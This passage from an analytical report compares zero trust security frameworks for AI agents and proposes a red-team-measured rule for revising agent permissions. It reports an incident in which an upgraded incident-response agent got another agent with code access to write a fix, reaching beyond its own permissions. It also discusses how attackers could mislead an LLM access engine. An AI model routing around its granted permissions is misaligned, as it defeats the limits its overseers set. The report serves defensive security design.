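The framework's lowest level is stricter than many companies' current practice because it no longer accepts permanent keys. But it still allows fixed roles, so an organization can meet it while relying on the weakest assumption in common practice, that permissions set in advance are enough. Continuous authorization appears only at the highest level, which Pomerium calls aspirational for most organizations. NIST's 2020 standard already called for checks to continue during use, so for many companies the framework postpones part of the original design.

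Anthropic expects the levels to move, with today's highest level later becoming the normal standard. That is sensible, but without dates or measurements, a company can't tell when its level has become inadequate. Pomerium sells a proxy that controls access to internal services, so it benefits if customers decide they need to move up a level soon.

The framework's most useful idea is to ask of each control, "Does this make the attack impossible, or just tedious?" (quoted in *Zero Trust, Zero Citations*). Anthropic had explained in April, in *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026), that extra steps between machines, unusual port numbers, rate limits and texted login codes mostly work by making attacks slow and tedious, which does little to deter an agent. Anthropic prefers hardware-bound credentials, expiring tokens, and removing network paths entirely.

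*Zero Trust, Zero Citations* objects that attackers also pay for computing. This is right, but how much that expense deters them depends on the target. A run of GPT-6.2 Astra against AISI's test network cost about $168. A control that made the attack ten times as long would raise the cost to about $1,680, which might protect a small shop but not a currency exchange holding billions of dollars.

Tedious controls are also more useful when someone is watching. If a rate limit stretches an attack from one hour to ten, responders have nine more hours to notice it. Resilient Cyber counts rate limits among the hard boundaries because ordinary software enforces them whatever the model decides, but they may still only delay the damage. For each control, an organization should ask how much time it adds and whether anyone will use that time.

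Anthropic and OpenAI differ on how much of containment to automate. According to Pomerium and Resilient Cyber, Anthropic wants software to collect evidence and people to decide on containment, although the framework's middle level already includes some automatic containment. OpenAI is working toward fully automatic shutdown in severe cases. Automatic pauses seem better for fast agents, as long as a person decides when to restart, because a mistaken pause is usually much easier to undo than a leak. A hospital or power company would need exceptions for systems that people depend on.

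### A model upgrade can outdate a policy

Clinton gives an example of why yearly reviews are too slow. Anthropic had an agent that helped staff respond to production failures. It could read system logs, use the company's chat service and draft documents. In November 2025 Anthropic replaced the model behind it, Claude Opus 4, with Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During a later incident, the agent found the cause, noticed that no person had arrived, and asked another agent with access to the code to write a fix.

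A person reviewed the repair before it went into use, so the controls worked. But the first agent could now achieve something its own permissions didn't allow, because it had worked out whom to ask. Clinton concludes that organizations should limit access and actions without counting on a model's present weaknesses. He also thinks a risk register that managers review quarterly can't keep up. Organizations should therefore test again when they adopt a new model, even if every permission stays the same.

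### Governments and permissions that follow the task

More than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped prepare a consensus document on AI safety after a conference in Singapore in May 2026. Under their definition of least privilege, an agent should have only the capabilities its current task and context require, and these should change as the task does. It should need explicit authorization to get more access, rather than inheriting it from broad permissions set at deployment.

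The contributors also divide the work. Developers limit permissions to the task and check tool calls before they run. The organization using the agent decides which actions need fresh approval, and cloud companies provide isolated environments for running it. This division helps because an organization can't enforce limits that its software doesn't support, but it creates gaps when each party assumes another has done its share.

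This position is close to NIST's original standard and rejects the common practice of fixed permissions. The agreement is broad but based more on expert judgment and existing guidance than on experiments. The contributors say that agreement on least privilege is much further along than methods for multi-agent systems. They also say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, which is a reason to finish current zero trust projects as well as revise the design.

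NIST is moving more slowly. Its concept paper on agent identity was open for comment until April 2. According to Biometric Update's *NCCoE seeks input on project to apply identity authorization standards*, NIST said the comments would help determine the project's scope and whether a demonstration was the right approach. After the comments came in, Galluzzo still described it as a planned project. Consultation may produce a better standard, but companies are giving agents access in the meantime.

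In their separate guidance on agents, NSA and its partner agencies recommend that organizations deploy agents in stages and keep reassessing them as threats change. That leaves each organization to decide which result should stop the next stage.

*Agentic-ZTA* (Roy, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a language model as the policy engine. The model consults other agents about identity, certificates, threats and policy before deciding whether to grant access. The system reached the right decision in 95.0% of test cases. At 320 requests an hour, the rate in the busiest part of the Hugging Face intrusion, that accuracy would produce about 16 wrong decisions an hour. Roy and colleagues argue that no compromised agent can approve access alone. This may be true of the consulted agents, but the language model makes the final decision, so an attacker who misled it could bypass them. To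 prevent this, the system would need ordinary software to enforce the consulted agents' refusals.

### Which revisions bring back a perimeter?

| Revision | Main change | Effect on zero trust |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research systems | Virtual machines and two layers of network restriction | Adds a perimeter around agents |
| Anthropic's framework | Stronger identities and narrower permissions | Amends it |
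| Controls that Clinton recommends | All outbound traffic goes through a proxy to approved destinations | Adds a perimeter around agents |
| Consensus from the Singapore conference | Permissions change with the task, and agents run in isolation | Amends common practice and adds some boundaries |
| NIST's planned project | Existing identity standards adapted to agents | Amends it |
| NSA's January guidelines | Instructions for existing activities | Completes it |
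| Roy and colleagues' prototype | Language models make access decisions | Amends the policy engine |

Anthropic's position is more mixed than its framework suggests. In April it called network segmentation a "backstop" behind identity checks. In July Clinton called a list of approved outbound destinations the strongest control against prompt injection. The two statements are compatible because an outbound restriction can stop an agent with valid access from sending data to an attacker's website. Identity checks can't do this, since they only decide which requests a service accepts.

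OpenAI's new perimeter is meant to keep agents in, whereas a firewall kept outsiders out, and an agent shouldn't be trusted just because it is inside. This is consistent with NIST's standard as long as every service still checks each request. But a company with strong sandboxes may stop checking what agents do to each other within them, which would recreate the weakness that zero trust was supposed to remove.

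### A revision rule written in advance

An organization can prepare for its security architecture to fail by agreeing on a rule for revising it before deploying agents. The rule specifies what to measure, which result requires action, who decides, how long they have, and which restriction applies in the meantime. OpenAI's 30-minute rule does the same for a single test run.

One suitable measure is the ratio of an agent's effective blast radius, as a red team finds it, to the planned one. A ratio of 1 means the limits held. Suppose a company's software agents should be able to reach 20 resources. Its rule, with illustrative figures, could look like this:

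| Part of the rule | Content |
|---|---|
| Measure | The ratio, counting every resource reached in any of ten red-team runs, each month and within a week of a model upgrade |
| Threshold | Above 1.5, the company must make repairs; above 3, it must also restrict the agents |
| Decision-maker | The head of security operations imposes the restriction; the chief technology officer decides on a redesign |
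| Deadline | One hour for the restriction, 14 days for repairs and a new test, and 90 days for a redesign |
| Temporary restriction | Agents can read planned resources but can't change them or connect to the internet |

Ten runs would cost about $1,680 at the price of AISI's test, and people would also need time to prepare and check them. The company counts the resources from all ten runs together because an attacker needs only one successful route.

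In March the red team reaches 24 resources, a ratio of 1.2, and the company takes no action. After the company upgrades the model in April, the red team reaches 70, a ratio of 3.5, and the head of security operations restricts the agents within the hour. Investigators find a forgotten key that opens 46 resources. They cancel it, and the red team again reaches 24 in a new test. Because the key explains the increase, the company lifts the restriction and keeps its architecture.

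In September the ratio rises to 3.2, with 64 resources within reach. This time every control works as specified. The agents need to write files to a shared store of software components, and other teams' machines run those files with much wider access. The company tightens the rules for the store, but the agents can still reach 56 resources in the next test, a ratio of 2.8. At the end of the 14 days, the decision passes to the chief technology officer, who can give the agents a separate store or withdraw them. If the officer does nothing, the restriction stays, because otherwise delay would be the easiest way to keep a failed design.

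The manager responsible for the agents could improve the ratio by enlarging the planned radius. If the plan listed all 64 resources, the September result would be a perfect 1. Someone outside the team should approve any additions, and the rule should cap the total. The ratio also gives a payroll database and a lunch menu equal weight, so the company needs a short list of resources that trigger the restriction whenever an agent reaches them without permission. It also needs separate measures for forbidden combinations of planned resources and for influence that persists after access is revoked.

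The thresholds should reflect normal variation, which the company could measure by repeating the test several times under the same conditions before adopting the rule. If the ratio varies between 1.1 and 1.4, a threshold of 1.2 would cause frequent false alarms, and managers would soon ignore them. The company should also count the ordinary tasks that the restriction would block, as Google counted incompatible traffic, so that it knows how much work would be disrupted before it has to impose the restriction in an emergency.

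Managers will still ask for exceptions when an important customer is waiting. The rule can allow them if each one has a fixed end date and a named person who accepts the risk. An exception renewed three times is a change to the architecture, and the chief technology officer should have to approve it as one.
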